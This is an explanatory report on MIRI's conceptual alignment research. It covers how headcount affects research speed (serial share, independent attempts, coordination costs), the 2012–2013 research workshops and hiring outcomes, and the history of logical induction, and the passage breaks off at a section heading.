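# Small-team conceptual alignment research: what MIRI and similar groups learned about adding researchers

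## Conceptual alignment research and the ways more people could speed it up

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers intend, including systems more capable than their makers. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A much smaller number do conceptual research, which means looking for definitions, problem statements and theories. They think nobody can engineer an "aligned agent" while both words remain vague. Groups of a few people have done most of this work, and the best known is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The people who run and fund such groups have a practical reason to ask whether hiring would speed up the research.

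Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute. It first aimed to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky came to doubt that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities concerned with existential risk. It focused on mathematical research from 2013, then worked mainly on a new program that relied on engineers from 2017 to 2020. MIRI (2025) reports that its team was largest in 2020 and its spending leanest in 2022, after it had scaled back. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, while keeping a small amount of alignment research in house.

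Agent foundations is the mathematical part of conceptual alignment research. It is the study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers, with the aim of understanding how an advanced AI could be aligned. Textbook decision theory treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on, like a person playing a video game. But a real AI system is part of the world and smaller than the rest of it. It has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other. MIRI published a first research agenda on such problems in 2014.

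MIRI calls the aim of this work deconfusion. Nate Soares, then its executive director, defined the term in a 2018 research update as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His simplest example is infinity. A ten-year-old wonders how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were not much less confused. Later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts, which a twenty-year-old student can now learn without being nearly as good a mathematician as Georg Cantor. The hard part only has to happen once, because people can then teach each other the clearer idea.

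Soares also described his confusion about what it means for a system to reason about the real world, which matters because some alignment difficulties appear only once a system does so. The chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo will not take over the world, however much computing power they get, and one reason seems to be that they reason only about a board. Reasoning about the real world might mean that the possibilities the system considers literally include reality as it is, but ancient humans reasoned perfectly well about the world with no idea that physical equations describe it. It could instead mean that the system builds small internal representations of the whole of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. Soares offered no third definition. He suspected that the questions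 themselves were confused, and that part of the alignment problem would have no precise name until somebody fixed them.

### Measuring progress when the output is a definition

*Agent foundations* (Alex Altair, 2025) places the field between ordinary science, which settles questions by experiment, and ordinary mathematics, which settles them by proof. The field studies something real, agents, but its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and its researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair has never felt that he lacked an experiment. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and in his view today's AI models do not display what he wants to understand. He takes as his example the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 by thinking hard about a notion he already had some experience with.

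A long reply under the essay attacked this. The commenter argued that humans and current AI models are both available as imperfect test cases, and that attempts at difficult science without feedback from observation have almost always failed. People remember Turing, the commenter said, because nobody writes histories of the formalisms that led nowhere. Another commenter answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that thought experiments and first-principles reasoning produced information theory and relativity's account of simultaneity. The critic has the stronger case on the need for an outside check, because without one a conceptual group must judge its progress largely by the opinion of people who already share its questions.

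Soares explained what progress would look like to such people by comparing what MIRI could do before and after logical induction. This 2016 MIRI result gives a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to do that, even in principle, and afterwards they could. Soares saw that change as the advance and called the paper an "artifact" of it.

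The number of papers a group publishes is a poor guide to its conceptual progress. A good definition tends to sound obvious once someone states it, so it makes an unimpressive paper. Soares complained that AI has no venue for announcing that one used to be confused about something and is now a bit less so, and he admitted that his own academic papers did a bad job of saying what the confusion had been. Conceptual progress also makes ideas shorter to state. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell, having read them, put the content into what Soares counts as three lines. Publication policy also affects the count, as when MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new results internal. Side results are often easier to finish than the central one, so a group can publish more without making progress on its main problem.

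The other obvious measure is influence. In the online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a commenter asked which of the institute's projects had been major successes and how MIRI could tell. An employee, speaking personally, replied that the Agent Foundations team had been a clear success because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in the wider AI field. Such influence is real evidence, but it appears years later, is judged mostly by insiders, and rarely shows how much the fourth or tenth member of a team contributed. For questions about headcount, a dated list of specific advances that names who had the key ideas is more useful than either measure alone.

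### From headcount to speed

A factory with twice as many workers can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra researchers help only to the extent that people can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

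Economists often summarize all this with one exponent, λ. They assume that effective research effort is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = ¾ for the economy as a whole. Doubling the researchers then multiplies effective effort by about 1.7, and twelve times the researchers give about 6.4 times the effort. A figure for a whole economy may not hold for a dozen mathematicians in Berkeley, and Trammell notes that economists have barely studied how far research can run in parallel. The exponent also doesn't explain why effective effort grows more slowly than the number of researchers. Four simple models illustrate different reasons.

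All of them involve research taste, the judgment of which problems and definitions are worth pursuing. People usually learn it by working with someone who has it. MIRI long made it a condition of employment. Soares wrote in 2018 that the institute had required an extremely close fit on taste, and that until recently it had known how to speed up its research only with a rather atypical breed of mathematician.

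### Serial share

Work is serial when one step cannot start until another has finished, and parallel when several people can work at the same time. Cataloguing how a current AI model behaves is mostly parallel. Defining an agent's "goal" may have to wait until somebody has a usable definition of an agent.

Suppose that one person would need one unit of time for a project and that a fraction *s* of the work is serial. With *n* people the serial part still takes *s*, while the rest shrinks to (1 − *s*)/*n*. The speed-up is therefore

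speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With half the work serial, two people are 1.33 times as fast as one, four are 1.6 times as fast, and twelve are about 1.85 times as fast. Adding more people can never more than double the speed. If only a tenth is serial, four people are 3.1 times as fast and the limit is ten times.

Soares gave a variant in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose alignment requires 1,000 person-years of work, of which 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces, each of which takes 25 years no matter who joins in. Forty people could then finish in 25 years, with four taking the long pieces and the other thirty-six doing five short ones each. A forty-first person would not speed this up, because the longest chain of dependent steps sets the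 limit, even though it is only a fortieth of the total labor.

MIRI said in 2018 that *s*, the serial share, is probably large for conceptual work. A commenter on Soares's note called mathematics and theory almost uniquely serial among human activities, and contrasted them with the speed of wartime engineering. A reply added that the share changes with the stage of a field, because once someone has invented the framework, many engineers can work within it in parallel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of researchers may take up the most parallelizable tasks first, which would leave later arrivals, including the next person a group hires, with work that is harder to divide.

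If this model fits, a group's important results should form a chain, each using the one before, and the time between results should not shrink much as the group grows. Newcomers would work, perhaps productively, on side results and exposition. Freeing up time for whoever is working on the next result in the chain would help more than another hire.

### Independent attempts

Without the chain, each person can try a separate approach. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *n* is the number of people. With *p* at 5 percent, ten people have a 40 percent chance and twenty have a 64 percent chance. The gain per person declines slowly, from five percentage points for the first person to a little over three for the tenth.

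How much time a group saves by pursuing several approaches at once depends on whether each approach has a minimum duration. If an approach is equally likely to succeed at any moment, with an average wait of 30 years, ten independent attempts reduce the average wait for the first success to three years. If every approach takes exactly 30 years, ten people pursuing ten approaches still wait 30. So a group can have plenty of independent approaches and still be limited by the minimum amount of serial work each one requires.

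The assumption most likely to be wrong is that researchers succeed or fail independently. If ten people share one intuition and will all be right or all be wrong about it, their combined chance of success is 5 percent, the same as one person's. If they are split between two unrelated intuitions, the chance is 9.75 percent. Trammell makes a similar point about near-identical copies of an AI system, suggesting that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum physics faster than a hundred Einsteins could have. Hiring for taste may therefore raise *p* for each recruit while making the recruits' failures coincide.

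Companies have long hedged their research by trying several approaches at once. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, finds that profits are higher when a firm combines parallel trials with successive rounds, though rounds after the second add little. A research group could do something similar by having several people explore separately, then work together on whatever looked most promising.

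If the model of independent attempts is correct, the record should contain many abandoned lines of research and a few successes in largely unrelated directions. A group twice the size would have nearly twice as many successes, provided the new people pursued different directions. Large groups whose members think alike would do no better than small ones.

### The best of many ideas

Sorting ideas into successes and failures may be too crude, because ideas differ in value and a field may advance mainly by its best one. Progress would then depend on how good the best of *n* ideas is likely to be. That depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how often an idea far above the average turns up.

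If the quality of ideas has a thin tail, such as an exponential one, the expected quality of the best of *n* ideas grows like log *n*. Going from ten ideas to a hundred then makes the best one about 1.8 times as good. Growth is even slower for a bell curve. With a power law, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds *x* falls off like *x*^(−*a*), and if *a* is greater than 1, the expected quality of the best idea grows like *n*^(1/*a*). Going from ten ideas to a hundred roughly triples it at *a* = 2 and makes it about eight times as high at *a* = 1.1, which is close to proportional growth.

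Those are large numbers of ideas, and the groups in question are small. With twelve ideas, the expected best is 3.1 times the average under both the exponential tail and the power law with *a* = 2. With a hundred ideas, it is 5.2 times the average under the exponential and 8.9 times under the power law. An observer could not tell from a dozen people's output which of the two distributions applied. Only a very heavy tail would be noticeable at that scale.

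In what Scherer calls a dartboard experiment, with outcome values drawn from a skewed distribution, the best number of trials falls as the cost of each trial rises. This matters for agent foundations, where a trial may take years of a rare kind of person's time. The model also assumes that somebody recognizes the best idea when it appears, which again depends on taste when nobody can run a test.

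If the value of research results is heavy-tailed, one or two results would account for nearly all of a group's value, long stretches would produce little, and the average output per researcher would be almost meaningless. The case for growth would then rest on the chance of finding one exceptional person or idea. If the distribution is thin-tailed, results would be of comparable worth, and a large group's best work would be only modestly better than a small group's.

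### Coordination

So far, this section has counted only salaries as the cost of adding people. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book about software projects, adds the work of training and coordination. Each newcomer needs training in the goals, the technology and the plan of work, so the training effort rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. If every part of the task also needs separate coordination with every other part, the coordination effort rises with the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A team of four has 6 pairs, and a team of twelve has 66.

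Suppose each pair of researchers needs to talk for one hour a week and everyone works forty hours. Four people spend three hours each in conversation and have 148 hours left between them. Twelve spend eleven hours each and have 348 left, so three times the people do about 2.4 times the work. The total peaks at 420 hours with twenty or twenty-one people, then falls to zero at forty-one, when conversations fill everyone's week.

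Training may become a limit sooner in a conceptual group, because newcomers most need to learn research taste and only a few people can teach it. A senior researcher who gives each newcomer four hours a week would spend a full 40-hour week on ten of them. The pair count, however, is a worst case, because people who pursue unrelated questions need not all talk to each other. Better tools, or a shared definition that saves an hour of explanation, also reduce the time each conversation takes. Trammell calls such things parallelization technology and treats them as an input to research in their own right.

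Where coordination is the main constraint, output per person should drop as a group grows, and the senior members' own work should suffer soon after new people arrive. Splitting the group into small teams should help, and so should hiring people who already share the group's concepts, though the independent-attempts model implies the opposite about whom to hire.

### Reading a record against the models

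The table compares the models at three team sizes, with the assumptions used above.

| What the model measures | 1 person | 4 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, if half the work is serial | 1 | 1.6 | 1.85 |
| Chance of at least one success, at 5% each | 5% | 19% | 46% |
| Expected best idea, exponential tail (average idea = 1) | 1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Expected best idea, power law with *a* = 1.1 (average idea = 1) | 1 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
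| Hours of work left per week, at one hour per pair | 40 | 148 | 348 |

A group may grow without speeding up because its work is serial or because it needs heavy coordination. If the constraint is purely serial, senior people's output holds steady when recruits arrive, whereas a coordination burden reduces it. The same slowdown can occur without any crowding if the easier problems were solved first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives this as the reason λ is so hard to estimate, even with data on a whole economy. To get around this, Trammell proposes giving teams of different sizes the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. Nobody has done that with conceptual alignment researchers, whose problems are seldom well defined.

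A group can also fail by chance. If ten people each have an independent 5 percent chance of success, all ten will fail about 60 percent of the time, so one group's failure is weak evidence of whether it was too large, too small or simply unlucky.

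## MIRI's research workshops of 2012 and 2013

After years of outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, MIRI started 2013 with a large audience and almost nobody to do mathematics. Between January and March, Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, and his colleagues spent dozens of hours rethinking the institute's plans, with advice from more than twenty outsiders. They decided to do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", their name at the time for a self-improving AI with humane values. MIRI (2013) explained that it was unclear whether further outreach would add much. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was also increasing its outreach, a new center at Cambridge was beginning its own, and both had a university prestige that MIRI could not match.

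Mathematics also looked easier to recruit for than MIRI's other subjects. Few people knew enough to do good work on AI strategy, or on philosophical questions such as how to extrapolate human values, but a mathematician could work on a precisely stated problem without sharing MIRI's views on AI. When MIRI posted a draft of one new result, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours. In October 2013 Muehlhauser defended the choice of mathematics to a few skeptics, and Open Philanthropy published a transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He said that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and that he wanted those people to think about strategy too. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher who had attended one of the workshops, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job, which was a real risk because recruiting with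 logic problems mostly attracts people who like logic.

MIRI started with workshops because they were a cheap way to learn how to produce this kind of research. It expected a small one to cost about $5,000, and it was unsure whether it would hire anyone in 2013. Muehlhauser hoped the workshops would make progress on open problems and help him decide whom to hire. He also hoped that other participants would keep working on the problems afterward.

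### The six workshops

Muehlhauser reported the attendance and results in MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

| Workshop | People | Length | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | 4 | 1 week | Core of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" |
| April 2013, Berkeley | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | 3 weeks | Progress on three open problems |
| July 2013, Berkeley | 8 | 1 week | A limit on learning mathematical truths from examples |
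| September 2013, Berkeley | 11 | 1 week | Better-posed problems in decision theory |
| November 2013, Oxford | 11 | 1 week | Partial results, developed further in December |
| December 2013, Berkeley | 13 | 1 week | Seven short technical reports |

The first workshop was an experiment with Yudkowsky, the Berkeley graduate student Paul Christiano, and two Google engineers, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They wanted to know how a system can reason about its own reasoning. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, one of those sentences would amount to "this sentence is false". The four replaced truth with a probability *P*, and required the system to be certain of any strict bounds on its own probabilities. For every sentence φ,

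if *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1.

A sentence that amounts to "my probability is below one half" then causes no contradiction. Its probability is exactly one half, but the system can determine its own probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin, so it cannot rule out a slightly lower value. MIRI (2013) described this as apparently the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but gives no way to compute them.

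In April 2013 MIRI brought together as many people and open problems as it could, to find out quickly which problems were tractable and who was likely to contribute. The participants improved the principle from November. They also made progress on the Löbian obstacle, which affects an AI that acts only on what it can prove. Such an AI cannot prove that a successor using the same proof system is trustworthy, because no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. The other advance concerned cooperation between programs. Its history is the best documented of any workshop result, because MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) draws on interviews with many of the contributors.

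The problem was whether two programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by relying on proofs about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Work on this problem began well before the workshop. In December 2011 Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, posted a formal model of a decision theory that he had developed with Vladimir Nesov. Nisan Stiennon, a graduate student at Stanford, applied it to cooperation two months later. Their posts inspired Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematics postdoc in Wisconsin, to formalize a related theory. Slepnev pointed out a fatal flaw in LaVictoire's attempt in August 2012. LaVictoire repaired it in September, and in October he noticed that his program failed his own test of optimality.

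LaVictoire explained his work to the others at the April workshop. Their adjustments led to a simpler class of programs, and Bárász and Herreshoff built software to compute how any two of them would treat each other. Near the end of the workshop, Christiano devised PrudentBot, which became the centerpiece of the paper. It cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but exploits a program that would cooperate with anybody. Checking the work took most of another year. At the September workshop, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that one proof was harder than LaVictoire had expected, and LaVictoire eventually cut the result. In December, Benja Fallenstein, a graduate student at Bristol, found and patched another gap. The paper went online in January 2014.

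Several people could contribute at once during three weeks, but the work before and after, about two years in all, was mostly serial. The extra people sped things up in April, when different participants produced the software and PrudentBot. But they already had a draft to work on, which LaVictoire had reached through a long exchange with a few people who knew the subject.

Muehlhauser judged that participants made less progress per day at the July workshop than at April's. Their main result was about a reasoner that learns from examples and eventually becomes certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this checkable property". They proved that it can end up giving probability zero to true statements one step more complex, of the form "for every number there is another that stands in this relation to it". Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote a report the same month, but MIRI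 (2014) didn't release it until seventeen months later.

Fallenstein (2013) explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the December participants wrote short, rough reports during the week and in the days after it. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists five authors. Fallenstein wrote three of the seven reports. Jeremy Hahn and Nate Soares, both at their first workshop, wrote one each, though Soares's described a construction of Fallenstein's. Several of the results also built on the July and November workshops, and on work Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done in between.

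Output did not rise in proportion to attendance. Four person-weeks in November 2012 produced the core of a paper that MIRI regarded as a breakthrough. The four workshops from July to December 2013 took 43 person-weeks and produced one limiting result, some sharper questions and the seven short reports. The comparison is a little unfair to the larger meetings, because the first group may have picked the most tractable problem, and Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on and off for years.

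### From 227 applications to two hires

MIRI put an application form online in June 2013 and had received 227 serious applications by the end of the year, 47 of which it had yet to process. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had little or no previous contact with MIRI. In total, 35 researchers took part that year, and seven more visited for only the first day of a workshop. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a faculty post of assistant professor or higher. When asked how happy they were to have come, first-time participants gave a median answer of 8.5 out of 10.

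Muehlhauser expected to hire two of the participants in the first half of 2014, and MIRI hired Fallenstein and Soares. Fallenstein had been to four workshops, and Soares had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended courses before the December workshop. Both started in April 2014, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). Yudkowsky had been the only full-time researcher at the end of 2013, so the two hires tripled the research staff. In 2015, however, Soares left his research role to replace Muehlhauser as executive director.

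The workshops look more productive over a longer period. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 34 participants besides Yudkowsky for 2013, and seven of them had joined the research staff by the end of 2017: Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire, Herreshoff, Demski, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch. Five of the seven were among the eleven outsiders at the April workshop, held before the application form existed. Only Soares and Demski were among the 23 people who first attended later that year. Those 23 are probably the same 23 who got in through the form, in which case the open call led to two research hires from 227 applications.

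People MIRI already knew were therefore much more likely to join its staff than people who answered a public invitation. This may be partly because the April workshop lasted three weeks rather than one, which gave MIRI and the participants more time to judge each other. MIRI may also have been more comfortable hiring people it knew, which would fit its emphasis on shared research taste.

### Muehlhauser's assessment

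Muehlhauser's impression was that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in 2000 to 2012 combined, and possibly more. The earlier public record consisted of only a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. MIRI first tried to produce public research of this kind in 2013. Muehlhauser's comparison left out most of the work on updateless decision theory, which volunteers outside MIRI had developed on a mailing list that grew out of a 2010 workshop.

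But when Muehlhauser included unpublished work, he thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 than MIRI and all its workshops made in 2013. Outsiders cannot check this, and it compares more than a decade of one person's thinking with one year of part-time work by many people. Still, Muehlhauser had no obvious reason to play down a program he had just started and wanted donors to support.

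He was disappointed by how little independent research the participants did afterward. They were bright, but almost all were under thirty and had published little. The established researchers MIRI most wanted often complained that its problems were not formal enough, or took more effort to understand than they were willing to spend. He also found that people who treated the problems as pure mathematics could work all day on something very close to MIRI's questions and still produce nothing useful to it. A week was little time to teach someone to distinguish MIRI's questions from similar ones.

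Better explanations would have helped, but the people who could write them were the ones doing the research. A paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on the Löbian obstacle took about two months of researcher time, when MIRI had hardly any full-time researchers. MIRI then tried a less time-consuming method for naturalized induction, the problem of how a reasoner should learn about a world that includes the reasoner. Yudkowsky put rough notes in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger worked with several others to turn them into readable posts, the first of which appeared in December 2013. Write-ups still took up researchers' time in 2016, and Soares later called this one of MIRI's main mistakes of that year, according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017).

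By mid-2014 MIRI had concluded that newcomers could rarely contribute much at a research workshop without better tutorials and more time with the problems first. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reserved research workshops mostly or entirely for veterans. The only one that year brought together nine veterans for nine days in May. MIRI still released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, compared with ten in 2013, seven of them the short ones from December. Part of the increase came from writing up older results, which was one reason for holding fewer workshops. The increase is at least consistent with the view that two more full-time people were more useful than several more weeks of visitors.

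### Other ways in, 2013 to 2017

MIRI now needed somewhere else for newcomers to learn the material. In May 2014 it launched MIRIx, a program that paid the expenses of mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers who organized their own workshops. According to MIRI (2014), these could range from several days of research on one problem to friends reading MIRI's papers together and then going out to dinner. By March 2015 there were 14 active groups, and around 85 people had attended at least once. MIRI sponsored 36 of these workshops in 2015 and dozens in 2016.

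Two of the MIRIx program's three stated aims were to find people to invite to MIRI's own workshops and people to hire, but the event that FHI hosted in Oxford drew Christiano, Nick Bostrom and others who already worked on AI risk. In early 2015 MIRI began paying especially productive participants for part-time research. Its annual reviews give the number of MIRIx events and attendees, but not the number of hires that came from them. MIRI discontinued the program in 2024.

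MIRI's list of recommended courses, online since March 2013, cost far less than the workshops. About a dozen people contacted MIRI about the list that year, and Muehlhauser credited it with preparing Soares in time for a workshop. In 2014, MIRI added a fuller guide to its own research.

In 2015 MIRI expected a surge of interest after an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, and it prepared a much larger effort (*An Astounding Year*, 2015). It ran six introductory workshops of about three days each between May and August. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 40 different guests and shows that Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky attended all six workshops, which comes to about 72 days of staff time. Three of the 40 guests were on the research staff by the end of 2017: Demski, who had already attended a workshop in 2013; Sam Eisenstat; and Scott Garrabrant, who later led the work on logical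 induction.

In July 2015 MIRI held its first summer fellows program, a three-week event run with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had grown out of MIRI's training in reasoning skills. The program yielded one full-time and two part-time researchers, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). A 16-day version followed in 2016, with 14 attendees who ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a two-day course on MIRI's agenda, then spent three days on research together and three on other activities, including forecasting practice and conversations with MIRI's researchers.

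MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits the summer 2015 workshops and fellows program with two job offers, to Garrabrant and Bárász. Bárász had been one of the four people at the first workshop, so MIRI can hardly have discovered him through the summer events. They may instead have persuaded him to join or given MIRI more confidence in him.

MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public in March 2015, after several months of private use, so that people could discuss unfinished research. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) lists early posts by Slepnev, Christiano, LaVictoire and others. MIRI's researchers and collaborators wrote 139 top-level posts there in 2015. People around the forum and the workshops could also correct each other. At the first workshop of 2015, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about using proof lengths to work out what would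 have happened if an agent had acted differently. Eisenstat, then working at Twitter, disproved both the original conjecture and a revised version.

Some of the workshops' best results came from collaboration among people who had met there. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, who all attended in April 2013, developed reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets agents reason about equally powerful agents without paradox. Jan Leike, a participant in the Oxford workshop, then worked with Taylor and Fallenstein to solve the grain of truth problem. This old problem in game theory is how players who learn about each other can hold beliefs that give some probability to what the others will really do. They presented the solution at a major AI conference in 2016. By then Critch had extended the robust cooperation result to programs with limited computing power. A count of hires would leave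 out all of these results, and it would leave out Leike, who never joined the staff.

The workshops were a slow way to enlarge MIRI's staff. MIRI went from three researchers to six during 2015, and in March 2017 it had seven research and assistant fellows, three short of its goal. At the end of that month, MIRI (2017) announced that it had hired Eisenstat and Herreshoff. The gap between a researcher's first workshop and their job at MIRI was four months for Soares, a year for Fallenstein, about two years for LaVictoire and Eisenstat, almost two and a half for Taylor and Critch, and more than four for Herreshoff.

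## Who contributed what to logical induction, 2013 to 2016

Scott Garrabrant had worked on one of MIRI's problems for almost two years before he came to a workshop. That work led to logical induction, which Soares used to explain what conceptual progress looks like. Garrabrant later wrote an account with dates, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, which names the people who supplied most of the key ideas. Few conceptual results have such a record, so logical induction is a good case for studying what each extra person added.

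### Prices for mathematical statements

You can be unsure what a computer program will output because you don't know its input and would have to look, or because you know everything about the program but haven't had time to work out the answer. A program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even is an example of the second case. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call this second kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Any statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

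Many researchers avoided the difficulty by changing the question, as Garrabrant noted in a post that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes. They assumed a reasoner who already knows every theorem and assigned probabilities only to statements that the axioms leave open. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced logical induction, instead describes someone who watches mathematicians and guesses which statements they will eventually prove, such as the abc conjecture or the claim that a certain program has a bug.

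Logical induction treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price as the statement's probability. Every day, a slow theorem-prover adds to its list of proved statements, and traders place orders to buy and sell. A trader is a program whose orders on day *n* may depend on all prices up to and including that day's. It is "efficiently computable" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*.

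To judge a trader, consider every way of labelling statements true or false that basic logic still allows, given what the prover has established by day *n*. Each such labelling *W* gives the trader's holdings a value. Write *T*ᵢ for the trades of day *i*, including the cash they cost or bring in. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) : *n* ≥ 1, *W* still allowed on day *n* }

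has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, put it more briefly: no polynomial-time strategy with finite risk tolerance earns unbounded profits.

A series of statements might each say that some digit of π is a 7, with the positions growing so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. If the digits look random to every fast program, a tenth of the statements are true, and no trader can pick out a group with a different proportion. If the market prices every new statement at 30 cents, a trader can sell one share and wait for the prover to settle the digit. If it is a 7, the trader pays out $1 and has lost 70 cents. Otherwise it keeps the 30 cents. It then sells a share in whichever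 statement is new by that time. After 1,000 settled sales it has taken in $300 and paid out about $100, an average gain of 20 cents per sale, so its profits have no limit.

The trader's losses have a limit. It never has more than one unsettled share, which can cost it at most 70 cents. Five 7s in a row at the start would put it $3.50 behind, but as the proportion of 7s approaches a tenth, its balance reaches a lowest point and then recovers. If it sold a share every day without waiting for the last one to settle, unsettled shares would pile up. Its possible losses would then grow without limit, because the proofs so far would allow all the statements behind those shares to be true.

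So this trader exploits the market, and prices that satisfy the criterion cannot stay at 30 cents. The same strategy works against any market whose prices keep returning to a fixed margin above 10 cents, and buying instead works when prices keep falling a fixed margin below it. The price of the *n*th statement on day *n* must therefore approach 10 cents. Later, when the prover works out the digit, the statement's price goes to $1 or zero.

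A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise the market could not price the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". The statement is true at any price below 50 cents, so a trader should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so a trader should sell it. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents trades at every price, but a continuous trader must have some price at which it neither buys nor sells. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

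Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties people had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. It cannot have another of the 17, certainty about every general law after enough examples, because of the limit that came out of MIRI's July 2013 workshop. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody can compute in advance how long its prices will take to become sensible.

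### A chance meeting in Los Angeles

Garrabrant began in June 2013 with a blog post about how to combine different probabilities for the same event. Over the next months he developed a procedure that finds a set of statements whose probabilities should sum to one but don't, shifts those probabilities toward the correct sum, and repeats. He conjectured that the procedure would converge, but did not prove it.

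In December Garrabrant described the idea to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local meetup for readers of the website LessWrong. Demski said it was either wrong or equivalent to a proposal he had published in 2012. Demski was right, and Garrabrant came to think Demski's version was better. It starts from a set of axioms, draws computer programs at random, favoring short ones, and adds the statements each program outputs to the set if they do not contradict what is already there. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the set.

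Anyone who knew where to look could have found Demski's prior, and reading it might have saved Garrabrant some months. Demski himself was harder to replace. Garrabrant calls their meeting very lucky because Demski was almost the only other person trying to do the same thing, and MIRI could hardly have hired another such researcher in 2013.

The two started a MIRIx group in Los Angeles in April 2014, by Garrabrant's dating a month before MIRI launched the program publicly. Garrabrant had not yet contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, although MIRI had been taking applications online since the previous June. The group soon gave up his proposal. They had noticed that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B, whereas under the ordinary rules of probability it can only raise it:

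*P*(B given that A implies B) = *P*(B) / *P*(A implies B) ≥ *P*(B).

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI and talked with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. They discussed giving a probability of one tenth to a very late digit of π being zero. This turned out to be the right question, though many people could have raised it. The statistician Leonard Savage had asked for something similar in 1967.

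### The Benford test

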